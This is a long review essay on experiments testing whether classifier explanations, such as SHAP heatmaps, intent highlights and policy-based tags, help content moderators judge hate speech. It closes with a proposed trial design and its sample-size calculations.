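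The two kinds of highlight therefore agree most when the classifier is right for good reasons, and differ when it makes a mistake. Moderators most need help with mistaken flags, so the success of intent highlights can't replace a test of SHAP or LRP.

The result is limited even as evidence that marking relevant text helps, because intent highlights also hint at whether a post is hate speech. A passage marked as a threat strongly suggests that it is, and the absence of marks suggests that it isn't. Random highlights remove both the hint and the correct location, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. Putting the correct label on the wrong words would separate the two effects.

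The posts were also favourable. Five senior moderators had picked them from a set of tagged posts, and the study kept only those on which at least four agreed. This gives the study reliable answers for measuring accuracy, which many moderation studies lack, but it leaves out posts that divide experienced people. It may also have removed some posts with bad tags. In practice, a tagger would sometimes mark a quoted insult as the author's own, and such errors could seriously reduce moderators' accuracy. On one question about abstracts, Ramírez and colleagues found an F1 score of 0.72 with plain text. In the group where a third of the documents had useful highlights, the score was 0.18 on documents whose highlights pointed to the wrong answer. Those documents may have been harder to begin with, but the drop is very large.

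Carton and colleagues tested highlights that explain a classifier, with 480 crowd workers and comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Participants estimated what share of other people had called each comment toxic, choosing from four ranges. The researchers included many comments that the classifier got wrong so that people couldn't do well just by agreeing with it. Participants were right 52.5 percent of the time with the prediction alone and 52.4 percent with highlights added. The highlights didn't change how often participants agreed with the classifier either. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a gain of five points.

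The highlights saved about two seconds per comment when people also saw the prediction. When people saw highlights without a prediction, they missed more toxic comments (35.3 percent, up from 27.6) and raised fewer false alarms. This may be because the classifier tended to highlight nothing in comments it scored as harmless, so toxic comments it misclassified looked harmless.

Another group saw keywords chosen by a much simpler model, so the keywords were not necessarily related to the prediction on the screen. This group's accuracy was 51.8 percent, not significantly different from that of people who saw the classifier's own highlights. For these participants, it apparently made little difference whether the highlights explained the prediction.

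The classifier selected its highlighted words as part of its own processing, so this wasn't a test of SHAP or LRP, and no group saw random highlights. But the result fits with *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2022), in which people tried to edit texts to make a classifier less confident. Popular methods of highlighting the words that influenced the predictions of BERT, a language model, made them no better at this than people who saw no explanation. Word weights did help when they came from a simple linear model, even one trained to imitate BERT. Carvallo and colleagues found a large gain from highlighting relevant text in the post, while neither of these experiments found a gain from highlighting the words behind a neural network's individual predictions. The tasks and texts differed too much for a direct comparison, but so far there is better evidence for highlighting the relevant text.

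## Professional moderators and highlights tied to the policy

Most of these experiments used students and crowd workers rather than professional moderators, who moderate all day and know the policy by heart. Only one published experiment seems to have measured how explanations affect professionals. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Agostina Calabrese, Leonardo Neves and colleagues timed 25 Snapchat moderators on 2,400 posts each. Highlights labelled with the parts of a rule saved the moderators 1.34 seconds per post, about 7 percent of their time, with no significant change in accuracy. Showing them the text of the rule saved no time. Calabrese was an intern at Snap, which owns Snapchat.

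### Labels for the parts of a rule

The posts came from PLEAD, a dataset that Calabrese, Ross and Lapata used in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (2022). It contains 3,535 posts, about a quarter of them harmless. Annotators sorted the hateful posts by type, such as threats or dehumanisation, and tagged the words that correspond to each part of the rule the post broke.

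In "Immigrants are parasites", the tags mark "immigrants" as the target and as a protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. Calabrese and colleagues call this a structured explanation. A SHAP heatmap would colour much the same words, but by how much each contributed to the classifier's score (0.25 and 0.55 for the invented classifier A) rather than by its role under the policy. A moderator can check the tags against the post by asking whether immigrants are the target, whether the rule protects them, and whether the comparison is dehumanising, which are questions the moderator has to answer anyway. The moderator can't tell from the post whether 0.55 is the right value for "parasites", because that depends on the classifier.

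The tags also make it easier to notice when a post lacks something the rule requires. "Artists are parasites" makes the same comparison and has a target, but it doesn't refer to a protected characteristic, so it doesn't break the rule. A heatmap of this post might well colour "parasites" just as red, and the moderator would have to work out what the pale colour of "artists" meant.

Another tag, negative stance, marks words an author uses to reject an insult. In PLEAD, it marks "Shut up" in the harmless post "Women like me are scum? Shut up". The post about the landlord also repeats an insult its author doesn't mean. A SHAP plot could give "Shut up" a negative value, which would show that the words lowered the score, but not that they reverse the meaning of the sentence before them.

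If a classifier made its decisions by placing such tags and then applying the rule to them, the tags would faithfully explain its final step, but not why it had tagged a particular word. The Snapchat experiment didn't use a classifier. Its tags came from the human annotations, with some deliberate errors, so it tested whether good tags help moderators, not whether they help anyone understand a model.

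### Three settings for every moderator

Each moderator judged 800 posts in each of three settings. In one, they saw only the post. In another, they also saw a description of the rule the post was supposed to break. Calabrese and colleagues call this a generic explanation because it is the same for every post under that rule. In the third, they saw the post with its tagged words highlighted and a legend for the colours.

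The 800 posts in a setting had this make-up:

| Posts | Break the policy? | Explanation, where there was one |
|---|---|---|
| 640 | yes | correct |
| 80 | yes | wrong |
| 80 | no | wrong |

The simulated classifier was therefore right about 90 percent of the posts and gave a correct explanation for 80 percent.

Calabrese and colleagues randomised the order of the settings, because practice alone could have made the tags look helpful if everyone had started with plain posts and finished with tags. Eight moderators started with plain posts, eight with rule text, and nine with tags. The researchers also divided the posts into three blocks and used each block a third of the time in each setting, so an easy block couldn't favour the tags. No moderator saw the same post twice.

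None of the moderators were new hires. Their only training for the task was one example of each screen, and they knew the researchers were timing them. Their instructions were to judge whether the post broke the policy, not whether the explanation was correct.

### The seconds saved

Moderators work at very different speeds. On plain posts, the fastest averaged 6.58 seconds and the slowest 45.03. Calabrese and colleagues separated these differences from the effect of the tags with a mixed-effects model, which can be written as

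$$t=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{tags}+\beta_2\,\text{length}+u_m+\varepsilon.$$

Here $t$ is the time moderator $m$ spends on a post, and "tags" is 1 if the post has tags and 0 if not. The term $u_m$ is how much slower or faster this moderator is than average, and $\varepsilon$ covers everything else. The model also accounts for longer posts taking more time. The coefficient of interest, $\beta_1$, is the number of seconds that tags add or save. The researchers tested whether the model fitted the data better with the tags term than without it.

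They estimated a saving of 1.34 seconds per post, with a standard error of 0.32 and a 95 percent interval of about 0.7 to 2.0 seconds. Moderators averaged 18.14 seconds per post, so someone who reviews a thousand posts would save about 22 minutes out of about five hours. For the rule text, they estimated a loss of 0.02 seconds (p = 0.94), with an interval of about 0.6 seconds in either direction.

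The moderators' answers to a survey afterwards help explain the result for rule text. Only 8 percent used the text consistently, while 80 percent looked at it only when in doubt and 12 percent ignored it. By comparison, 60 percent used the tags consistently. Moderators who apply a rule every day have little reason to reread it, although the text may still help with an occasional puzzling post.

The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) suggests that a language model can reduce reviewers' mental load by highlighting the relevant clauses of a policy. That may be true for volunteers on a forum with a long list of rules. Calabrese and colleagues measured time, not effort, so their result doesn't rule this out, but it gives no reason to expect professionals to work faster when shown the relevant rule.

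The tags made moderators faster, whereas Carvallo and colleagues found that intent highlights made crowd workers slower but more accurate. Professionals already know what counts as a dehumanising comparison, so perhaps they can use such a tag quickly. They may also have had less to learn from it.

We also can't tell which feature of the tags saved time. No setting had highlights without labels, or labels on randomly chosen words, so the saving could come from the labels, from the position of the highlights, or partly from the colour itself.

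### Who became faster

Calabrese and colleagues also compared each moderator's speed with and without explanations. With tags, 36 percent were significantly faster, 52 percent didn't change significantly, and 12 percent were slower. All three of the slower moderators had seen the tags in their first round. The paper gives enough detail to reconstruct the split by order:

| Setting | Faster | No significant change | Slower |
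|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, seen first (9 people) | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Tags, seen second or third (16 people) | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Tags, everyone | 9 | 13 | 3 |
| Rule text, everyone | 5 | 13 | 7 |

The researchers suspect that unfamiliar posts slowed the moderators down at first, which would have made whichever setting came first look slow. In the survey, 48 percent of the moderators said the posts differed from the ones they usually review in slang, abbreviations and topics. Most of them normally review posts that combine text with other media, and hate speech isn't the violation they see most often. One of the three slower moderators reported ignoring the tags altogether, so the tags probably didn't slow that person down.

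This supports the tags, but the rule text results reveal a problem with the statistics. If rule text had no effect and nothing else changed between rounds, only about one moderator in 25 should show a significant change, but twelve did. Probably the text helped some people and hindered others to some extent, and speeds also shifted somewhat between rounds for other reasons, such as practice or tiredness.

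The published model gives each moderator a separate baseline but assumes that tags save everyone the same number of seconds, and it doesn't account for the order of the settings. Its standard error is therefore too small for predicting the effect on other moderators. If the change in an individual's average time had a standard deviation of 4 seconds, a rough guess that would fit the number of significant changes, then with 25 people this variation alone would give the average change a standard error of $4/\sqrt{25}=0.8$ seconds. The interval for the tags would then run from about 3 seconds saved to a third of a second lost.

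Counting people instead of seconds also gives a less certain result. Of the 12 moderators whose speed changed significantly with tags, nine got faster. If tags were as likely to slow people down as to speed them up, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 15 percent of the time. This test is crude because it ignores how much each person's speed changed and leaves out the other 13 moderators. A model that accounts for the order of the settings would be better, and somebody could fit one to the anonymised decisions that Calabrese and colleagues have released. The tags probably do save some time, but for now the evidence is weaker than the published p-value (below 0.001) suggests.

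Of the 25 moderators, 84 percent preferred the tags, 8 percent preferred the rule text and 8 percent had no preference. Preferences alone are weak evidence, since fraud analysts rated SHAP well even though it slowed them down, but the moderators were also faster with the tags.

### What happened when the tags were wrong

Faster decisions don't help a platform if moderators make them by skimming. Calabrese and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy with either kind of explanation, but for most of the posts this is weak evidence that moderators weren't skimming.

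Individual moderators' accuracy on plain posts ranged from 73.13 to 92.13 percent. Nine in ten posts broke the policy, so a moderator who accepted every report would have scored 90 percent. A display that led moderators to accept every report could therefore raise some of their scores, even though they would wrongly remove every harmless post.

(The low scores don't show that the moderators were bad at their jobs. The answer key came from crowd workers' annotations, which the researchers adapted to Snapchat's policy, whereas platforms normally treat moderators' decisions as the standard.)

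The 80 hateful posts with wrong tags can't reveal overreliance either. In one, the writer plans to travel with a trans boyfriend and calls people in Muslim countries terrorists. The correct tags mark the insult to people in Muslim countries, while the wrong ones mark the boyfriend as the target. A moderator who believed the wrong tags would still correctly remove the post. These posts can test whether an odd explanation makes people reject a correct report, but the researchers found no significant sign of that.

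Overreliance could show up only on the 80 harmless posts. To make their tags wrong, the researchers either invented a tagged phrase or deleted a negative-stance tag. The post "Women like me are scum? Shut up" appeared with "women" tagged as a protected target and "are scum" as a dehumanising comparison, but with no tag on the words that reject the insult. The researchers also edited the wrong tags by hand so that moderators couldn't easily dismiss them. This is a good test because the tags support a mistaken report much as a plausible heatmap would.

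Accuracy on these posts didn't change significantly, but the test could have missed a real drop. Calabrese and colleagues plot the results without printing the averages, and their description doesn't make clear whether they pooled all the decisions or compared each moderator's average. If they pooled the 2,000 decisions on harmless posts in each setting, a drop of about three percentage points would have been significant. If they compared the averages of the 25 moderators, and those averages varied by 15 points, the drop would have had to reach eight or nine points.

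The experiment gives some evidence against a large effect. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, one wrong explanation from GPT-3.5 lowered crowd workers' accuracy on a post by nearly 16 percentage points, and this experiment would very probably have detected an average drop of that size. It is much weaker evidence against a drop of two points, which would mean 200 more wrongful removals a day on a platform that mistakenly flags 10,000 harmless posts daily.

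The moderators may also have been unusually alert. A fifth of the tag sets were wrong, and some moderators noticed and complained. They stressed in the survey that they used the tags as a guide and still had to read the post for context. People might become less careful after months with tags that are nearly always right, but an experiment with 800 tagged posts can't test this.

It also never showed moderators a harmless post with its negative-stance tag in the right place, which is where the tags could be most useful. All the explanations of harmless posts were deliberately wrong. That makes sense for simulating a classifier's mistakes, since a classifier that noticed the negative stance wouldn't have flagged the post. But people also report posts, and a correct negative-stance tag could help a moderator judge a reported post that quotes an insult.

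### Tags made by machines

Calabrese and colleagues used human tags because the best available model had scored only 52.96 percent on production F1, a measure that gives partial credit for partly correct tags. They worried that if about half the explanations were wrong, they couldn't find out whether correct ones help.

That was a sensible choice for the experiment, but it means that the 1.34-second saving came from tags more accurate than any existing system could produce. If wrong tags had no effect on time, each correct set must have saved about 1.7 seconds to produce that average with 80 percent correct. With only half correct, the average saving would fall to about 0.8 seconds. If each wrong set instead added 1.34 seconds in both cases, the average saving would fall to about 0.3 seconds. Moderators might also stop looking at tags that are so often wrong.

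Language models have improved a lot since then, at least at deciding whether a post breaks a policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest that uses a language model to label content and generate a brief rationale. Its accuracy was within about 3.2 percent of human reviewers'. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) reports that on adult content, language models did about as well as a single non-expert reviewer but worse than policy experts.

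These results cover whole posts. A model can correctly label a post a violation but tag the wrong person as its target, as in the post about the boyfriend. The closest evidence on tags again comes from Carvallo and colleagues. Their machine-made highlights helped crowd workers, but only on posts that most senior moderators had agreed about. A platform would need to check the tags separately from the labels for whole posts.

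The way developers obtain training data could also bias tags towards removal. For *MoMoE* (2025), a system meant to assist moderators of online communities, researchers had GPT-4o name the rules broken by comments removed from Reddit. They instructed it to pick the most likely rule even if it found no violation. This is a practical way to sort thousands of removals, but it also assigns a broken rule to comments that were removed by mistake. A system trained on such data to explain posts could learn to cite the policy to justify a mistaken flag.

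The most common reasons the moderators in the Snapchat study gave for being unsure about a post in their usual work were slang, unfamiliar words or symbols, and missing cultural context. Tags don't address these difficulties. For example, a tag can mark an unfamiliar word as derogatory, but it doesn't explain what the word means or who uses it. Calabrese and colleagues suggest adding a written explanation for complex posts, which they think could improve accuracy, though not speed.

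### No second trial with professionals

No other trial of explanations with professional moderators seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Carvallo and colleagues built on the Snapchat study but recruited participants through a crowd-work site. Sekwenz and colleagues tested ordinary users who report posts. They recommend that future studies take place on real platforms and follow reports through to moderators' decisions.

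Researchers can recruit professional moderators for studies. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) surveyed 166 people who worked as moderators, recruited mostly through emails to a technology company's contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. But it studied the work's toll on mental health and didn't test any explanations.

In the closest later experiment, *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), people reviewed AI-generated product advertisements with or without a list of faults found by AI judges. On the same 60 advertisements, the median review took 4.1 minutes with the list and 2.9 minutes without it. For reviewers paid $20 an hour, the extra time adds about 40 cents to each review's cost.

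One reviewer checked advertisements both with and without the findings. Without them, this person marked the product as wrong in 25 percent of scenes in the first 20 advertisements and 12 percent in the last 20, while the median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings, the share stayed between 50 and 61 percent. The findings may have helped the reviewer stay attentive, or the reviewer may simply have kept accepting them. Checking whether a bottle looks like its catalogue photograph is much more clear-cut than judging the landlord post, so this is only weak evidence about moderation. But it is a reason to doubt that every kind of explanation would save professionals time.

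### Choosing in advance when to trust a classifier

A moderator who sees one explained post has little evidence for deciding whether the classifier is reliable. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) had people make that decision before any flags reached the queue, an approach they call conditional delegation. People looked at how a classifier handled many comments and wrote rules for when to trust it. Under the rule "parasites", the system acts on a comment only if it contains that word and the classifier flags it. Other flags could go to a person.

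Some Reddit moderators already use a tool called AutoModerator, which can report every comment that contains a chosen word. Under conditional delegation, the classifier is meant to remove the false alarms from those reports. The word "you" would be a poor AutoModerator rule because it appears in so many harmless comments, but it worked well as a conditional delegation rule on Wikipedia comments because the classifier was good at distinguishing personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word.

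The main outcome was precision, the share of reported comments that really are toxic. For a set of rules $R$, it is

$$\text{precision}(R)=\frac{\text{toxic comments that are flagged and match a rule in }R}{\text{all comments that are flagged and match a rule in }R}.$$

A common word with poor precision can make an otherwise precise set of rules much less precise. Suppose that 100 flagged comments contain "parasites" and 90 of them are toxic, while 300 others contain "immigrants" and 180 of those are toxic. The two rules have precisions of 90 and 60 percent, which average 75 percent. Together they match 400 comments, of which 270 are toxic, so their joint precision is 67.5 percent. This is below the average because the less precise rule matches more comments.

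The participants were 240 crowd workers, who each wrote at least ten rules for comments from either Wikipedia, which the classifier was trained on, or Reddit, where it was much less accurate. One group worked without the classifier and wrote AutoModerator-style rules. The others saw the classifier's predictions. Some saw only the predictions, some also saw the words behind each prediction highlighted, and some saw those highlights and a list of the 15 words the classifier relied on most often.

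The classifier was more precise when combined with the workers' rules than when it acted alone, on both sets of comments (p < 0.001). The combination also beat the AutoModerator rules on Wikipedia comments, but not on Reddit comments, because the classifier was too weak there. Adding the workers' rules reduces coverage, since the system no longer acts on flagged comments that match no rule. Acting only on high scores is another possible way to raise precision, but it wasn't enough on Reddit comments, where only 58 percent of the flags were right even with a cut-off of 0.93.

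Neither kind of explanation significantly improved the rules. The list of 15 words helped people write rules faster than they did with predictions alone (p = 0.031), apparently because they copied words from it. On Reddit comments, however, rules from people who saw the list had lower joint precision than rules from people who saw only predictions (p = 0.028) or nothing from the classifier (p = 0.004). Lai and colleagues point to one common swear word on the list, which is a good sign of an attack in Wikipedia comments but is often harmless on Reddit. People seem to have assumed that the words the classifier used most were also the words it used well.

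A tool could prevent that mistake by showing how often flags with each word were correct, since moderators usually have past decisions to calculate this from. The highlights on individual comments didn't do similar harm, perhaps because they were too scattered to suggest particular rules.

Keyword rules can't detect that an author is quoting someone, so if the moderators trust the classifier on "parasites", the system will also act on the classifier's mistaken flag of the post about the landlord. The rules suit plain insults better, where they could keep some false alarms out of the queue. Lai and colleagues had already run a version of their classifier without such rules on a Reddit forum, where the moderators asked them to shut it down because it reported too many harmless comments.

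## A study that would test a heatmap with moderators

Nobody seems to have published a trial that gave professional moderators a SHAP or LRP heatmap and measured their decisions. A platform could run one with 144 moderators. Each would judge posts for about an hour a day over four days, then take tests of how well they understood the classifier. Most of the design could come from two earlier experiments. The Snapchat study had 25 real moderators, but it used no heatmaps and only simulated mistakes. Amarasinghe and colleagues tested SHAP with a real model's mistakes in their fraud study, but with only three analysts.

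### Five displays

| Display | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Post only | Shows how moderators judge the posts by themselves |
| Label and confidence | Shows what the classifier's output adds |
| Label, confidence and heatmap | Shows what the heatmap adds to that output |
| Label, confidence and random heatmap | Shows how much of the heatmap's effect comes from colour as such |
| Label, confidence and structured tags | Shows whether labels from the policy work better than colours |

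The main result would be how differently moderators perform with the heatmap than with only the label and confidence. Lundberg and colleagues tested SHAP with five anaesthesiologists, who had to spot patients at risk of low oxygen. Amarasinghe and colleagues object that the doctors had either a model with SHAP or no model, so the model's score could explain the whole improvement.

The platform chooses one method in advance, such as SHAP. The same shade of red should stand for the same SHAP value in every post, and no cut-off should hide the weaker words. Otherwise a bad result might come from the colouring rather than the method.

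A program makes the random heatmap by shuffling each post's SHAP values among its nouns, verbs and adjectives. This keeps the amount of colour the same and avoids bright red on words like "the", which would show moderators that the heatmap is random. The structured tags come from the platform's best tagging program, with its mistakes left in. Tags written by people would have an unfair advantage over a heatmap that has to work with a real classifier.

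Every moderator judges four blocks of 200 posts, one block a day. Three blocks are the same for everyone: post only, label and confidence, and structured tags. In the remaining block, 48 moderators see the real heatmap, 48 see the random one, and 48 see the label and confidence again. Nobody sees both heatmaps, because a moderator who notices that the random colours are meaningless will probably ignore the real ones too.

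### Posts, people and training

The trial uses 1,600 text posts drawn at random from the moderators' queue. The classifier flagged most of them, but it scored some as harmless that users had reported, so the sample includes its misses as well as its false alarms.

The study must use mistakes the classifier actually made. If researchers invent the mistakes, they also decide how odd the heatmaps for wrong flags look, and therefore how much warning moderators get from them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should, and seven of them used a simulated AI.

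The sample should also have the same proportion of mistakes as the real moderation queue. The fraud analysts seemed to do worse with the model's score than without it when half the sample was fraudulent, but better with it at the real fraud rate. Other things had also changed between the two tests, but moderators who expect most flags to be correct could similarly misjudge a sample altered to include more mistakes.

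Participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were novices. This trial needs moderators who already apply the policy, because a highlight might help a novice only by showing what kind of words the policy is about.

Three senior moderators write the answer key, each working alone and without seeing the classifier's output. If they disagree about a post, it stays in the trial and the researchers report its results separately. Dropping these posts would remove many of the ambiguous cases that platforms expect human moderators to decide.

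The Snapchat moderators had no training beyond one example of each screen. In this study, moderators would get about 20 minutes of training before each block, including practice posts with feedback. The heatmap training has to explain that red marks a word that raised the score, whether or not the word is offensive, and include a wrong flag whose heatmap looks sensible. Training for the other displays should show the same number of the classifier's mistakes. Otherwise, an improvement that seems to come from the heatmap could come from what moderators learned about the classifier through feedback.

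### Why ratings and prediction tasks aren't enough

A much cheaper study would ask moderators which display they prefer or have them predict the classifier's output, but either method can lead researchers to choose the wrong display.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two explanations from a simulated AI that judged whether a plate of food was high in fat. One showed four similar plates and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In one experiment, 183 crowd workers predicted the AI's answers. In another, 102 workers judged the plates themselves, most of them with the AI's advice.

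| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction task: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Prediction task: correct | 64% | 64% |
| Decision task: preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preference reversed between the two tasks. In the decision task, most people preferred the ingredient list, although it made them much more likely to follow the AI's mistakes. The prediction task did not show this difference, since people predicted equally well with either explanation.

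Overall accuracy would not have shown it either. The AI was right about 75 percent of the plates, so the figures in the table give an overall accuracy of about 74 percent with similar plates and 73 percent with ingredient lists. Neither explanation was a heatmap. Only 65 people saw both in the decision task, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated the two experiments and got the same main results.

A prediction task may make people study the explanation, because they can't do the task without it. People making a decision can skip the explanation, and often do. A moderation trial should therefore test understanding after the moderators have made their decisions. Testing it earlier could teach them to pay more attention to the heatmap than they would at work.

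Later studies also found that people's ratings don't always match their performance. The fraud analysts were sure of their decision for 36 percent of payments with LIME and 24 percent with the score alone, yet they lost the most revenue with LIME (though not significantly more). Shymanski and colleagues found only a weak correlation between satisfaction with an explanation and later test scores. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), useful explanations clearly improved people's scores, but ratings in the final survey didn't differ significantly from those for empty explanations or none. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that explanations can affect people's impressions and their performance in opposite directions.

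Moderators should still rate each display at the end of its block, though a good rating can't make up for worse decisions. A platform needs to know if they find the colours unbearable after an hour.

The researchers should interview the moderators only after the rest of the study is finished. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud while judging plates of food, eight preferred the explanations that showed similar plates, as participants in the prediction task had. Talking about the explanations had probably made the 11 people think harder about them.

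### Testing what moderators understand

A reading quiz tests whether moderators know what the colours mean. Kares and colleagues asked three multiple-choice questions after their instructions, sent anyone who got one wrong back to the instructions, and excluded those who failed again. That makes sense for comparing heatmaps among people who can read them. But a platform can't exclude moderators who misread its screens, so this trial keeps them and reports how many there were. Some questions should have "the heatmap doesn't show this" as the right answer, such as whether a post would still be flagged without its palest red word.

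After the last block, moderators take a forward prediction test, in which they see 40 new posts without heatmaps and predict whether the classifier flagged each one. Ten are correct flags, ten are false alarms, ten are misses and ten are harmless posts that the classifier did not flag. A moderator who correctly identifies which posts break the rule and predicts that the classifier flagged exactly those will therefore score 50 percent. Colin and colleagues balanced their photographs for the same reason, and added an easy question to each test to catch people who weren't paying attention.

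By then, moderators may have forgotten what they learned from the heatmap. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* describes this problem in an earlier study and addresses it by giving one test after every two explained examples. The trial can do the same. Each of the three groups would see the examples as they appeared in its own block, with a real heatmap, a random heatmap or no heatmap.

In a third test, moderators name the one word whose removal would lift the flag, or answer that no single word would. The researchers check the answer by deleting the word and running the classifier again. For example, the invented classifiers A and B have identical SHAP plots for "Immigrants are parasites", and the platform flags any score above 0.60. Deleting "immigrants" lowers A's score to 0.50, which lifts the flag, but lowers B's only to 0.65. "Immigrants" is therefore the right answer only for A, and moderators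 can't tell that from the plot alone.

The study should also score, on the same test, a program that always picks the reddest word in the heatmap. If the program scores higher than the moderators, they would have done better to pick the reddest word every time.

Half of the posts in this test should come with the heatmap and half without, because moderators may be able to use a heatmap without learning anything from it. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, participants edited hotel reviews to change a linear classifier's output. Those who could see the classifier's word weights succeeded with 36.7 percent of the reviews, compared with 8.2 percent for those who saw no weights. On later reviews, where nobody saw the weights, the first group succeeded with 16 percent and the second with 15 percent.

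### Measuring what moderators do

People rely on a classifier appropriately if they accept its output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that researchers often measure reliance on good and bad outputs separately. A moderation trial has to do the same.

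Suppose moderators judge 100 flagged posts, 80 of which break the rule, so the classifier is right about 80 and wrong about 20.

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags accepted (of 80) | 72 | 78 |
| Wrong flags accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Wrong flags corrected (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Agreement with the classifier | 80% | 92% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 84% |

Without the heatmap, moderators are right about 84 posts, removing 72 violations and keeping 12 harmless posts. With it, they are still right about 84, but they remove 78 violations and keep only 6 harmless posts. The heatmap has cut underreliance from 10 percent to 2.5 percent and raised overreliance from 40 percent to 70 percent. A study that reported only accuracy would find no effect, and one that reported only agreement with the AI would find an improvement of 12 points.

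For the platform's users, six more violations come down, but six more people lose a harmless post. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a wrongful removal counts double, the weighted total of mistakes rises from 24 to 30, but if a missed violation counts double, it falls from 24 to 18. The platform should set these weights before the trial, perhaps separately for threats and insults, as Amarasinghe and colleagues did when they priced the two kinds of mistake about fraud.

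Some of the 14 wrong flags might have fooled moderators even without a classifier. To separate these cases, most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked people for an answer before showing the AI's advice and let them revise it afterwards. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives two measures for this arrangement:

$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{wrong first answers changed to match a right AI}}{\text{all wrong first answers where the AI was right}},$$

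$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{right first answers kept against a wrong AI}}{\text{all right first answers where the AI was wrong}}.$$

RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. A person with perfect judgement about the AI would score 1 on both.

But moderators normally see a post and its flag together, and having to commit to an answer first could make them more critical. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people did best when they had to answer first. Weerts and colleagues stopped asking for a first answer in their second experiment, partly because showing everything at once was closer to real alert processing. The post-only block can provide much of the same information as a first answer, because other moderators judge the same posts there without the classifier. If moderators remove 25 percent of the wrongly flagged posts without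 the label and 40 percent with it, the label accounts for the extra 15 percentage points. This comparison measures only the average effect, so it can't show which moderator changed their mind about which post.

Moderators in the trial can also escalate a post, as they can at work. The researchers should report accuracy twice, once with escalated posts counted as correct and once with them excluded. Otherwise a display that led moderators to escalate every difficult post could seem to improve their accuracy. The total time recorded for each display should include the time senior colleagues spend on escalated posts.

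When moderators remove a post, they also choose a penalty, which the researchers compare with the senior moderators' choice. A heatmap could make penalties harsher without changing removals, for example by drawing attention to a slur.

To measure workload and discomfort, the trial can use the same questionnaires as Nguyen and colleagues: the NASA Task Load Index and the negative feelings from the Scale of Positive and Negative Experience. Moderators rate their feelings before and after each block. Two hundred posts are a better test than the 12 tweets in the original study, and a night between blocks gives distress from one display some time to fade before the next.

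### How many moderators

Suppose moderators are right 85 percent of the time with the label and confidence, and the platform wants to detect a change of three points. For two accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average $\bar p$, the usual formula for the number of judgements per display is

$$n=\frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of this size. The formula gives about 2,030 judgements for a rise from 85 to 88 percent and about 2,400 for a fall to 82 percent, because results vary more as accuracy gets closer to 50 percent. A trial meant to detect harm as well as benefit should use the larger number.

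This would be enough if 2,400 different people judged one post each. Judgements by the same person resemble each other, since a careful moderator is careful all day, so they carry less information. *The use of the cluster randomized crossover design in clinical trials* warns that an analysis that ignores such grouping can make results look more precise than they are. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

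$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of judgements per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. *Randomized community trial on nosocomial infection control educational module for nurses*, the plan for a trial in Yemeni hospitals, used this correction with a correlation of 0.05 between nurses in the same hospital. If each moderator judges 100 posts and the correlation is also 0.05, the factor is 5.95. The trial then needs about 14,300 judgements per display, or 143 people. Two separate groups would need 286 people, and five would need 715.

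The correlation of 0.05 is probably cautious. It would mean that moderators' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 8 points. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, the 25 moderators' accuracies on plain posts ranged from 73 to 92 percent, which suggests a standard deviation of about 5 points and a correlation of about 0.02. With that correlation, 72 people per display would be enough.

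A crossover like the one Weerts and colleagues used saves far more, because each moderator serves as their own comparison. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a factor for this design, which with $m$ posts per display becomes

$$1+(m-1)\rho-m\eta.$$

Here $\eta$ is the correlation between a person's judgements in one block and in another. If $\eta$ is 0.04, the factor for 100 posts falls from 5.95 to 1.95, and 47 people in total are enough to test both displays.

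That saving depends on a guess about $\eta$, which will be lower if moderators' accuracy shifts a lot from day to day, or if the heatmap helps some and confuses others. *Communicating benign biopsy results by telephone in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, a plan for another crossover trial, had no estimate of this correlation and assumed it was zero. Here, that assumption would raise the number from 47 to 143. A study with moderators could instead estimate the correlation before recruiting anyone, because the anonymised Snapchat decisions cover three blocks per person.

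The number of wrong flags also limits what the trial can detect. If the classifier is wrong about one post in five, 100 posts give only 20 chances to observe overreliance, so each block has 200 posts. With 48 moderators and the same correlations, the trial could then detect a change of about 2.6 points in accuracy and about 5 points in overreliance, from a starting rate of 40 percent. Different moderators see the real and random heatmaps, so the differences between those two would have to be larger, about 3.6 and 7 points. For forward prediction, the smallest detectable difference between two groups would be about 8 points, so the trial could miss a gain as small as the one Alqaraawi and colleagues found with cats and horses.

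These calculations allow for differences between moderators but not between posts. If the 1,600 posts happen to include many of one unusual kind of mistake, adding moderators won't correct for that. The analysis should treat both moderators and posts as samples and let the heatmap's effect vary across each.

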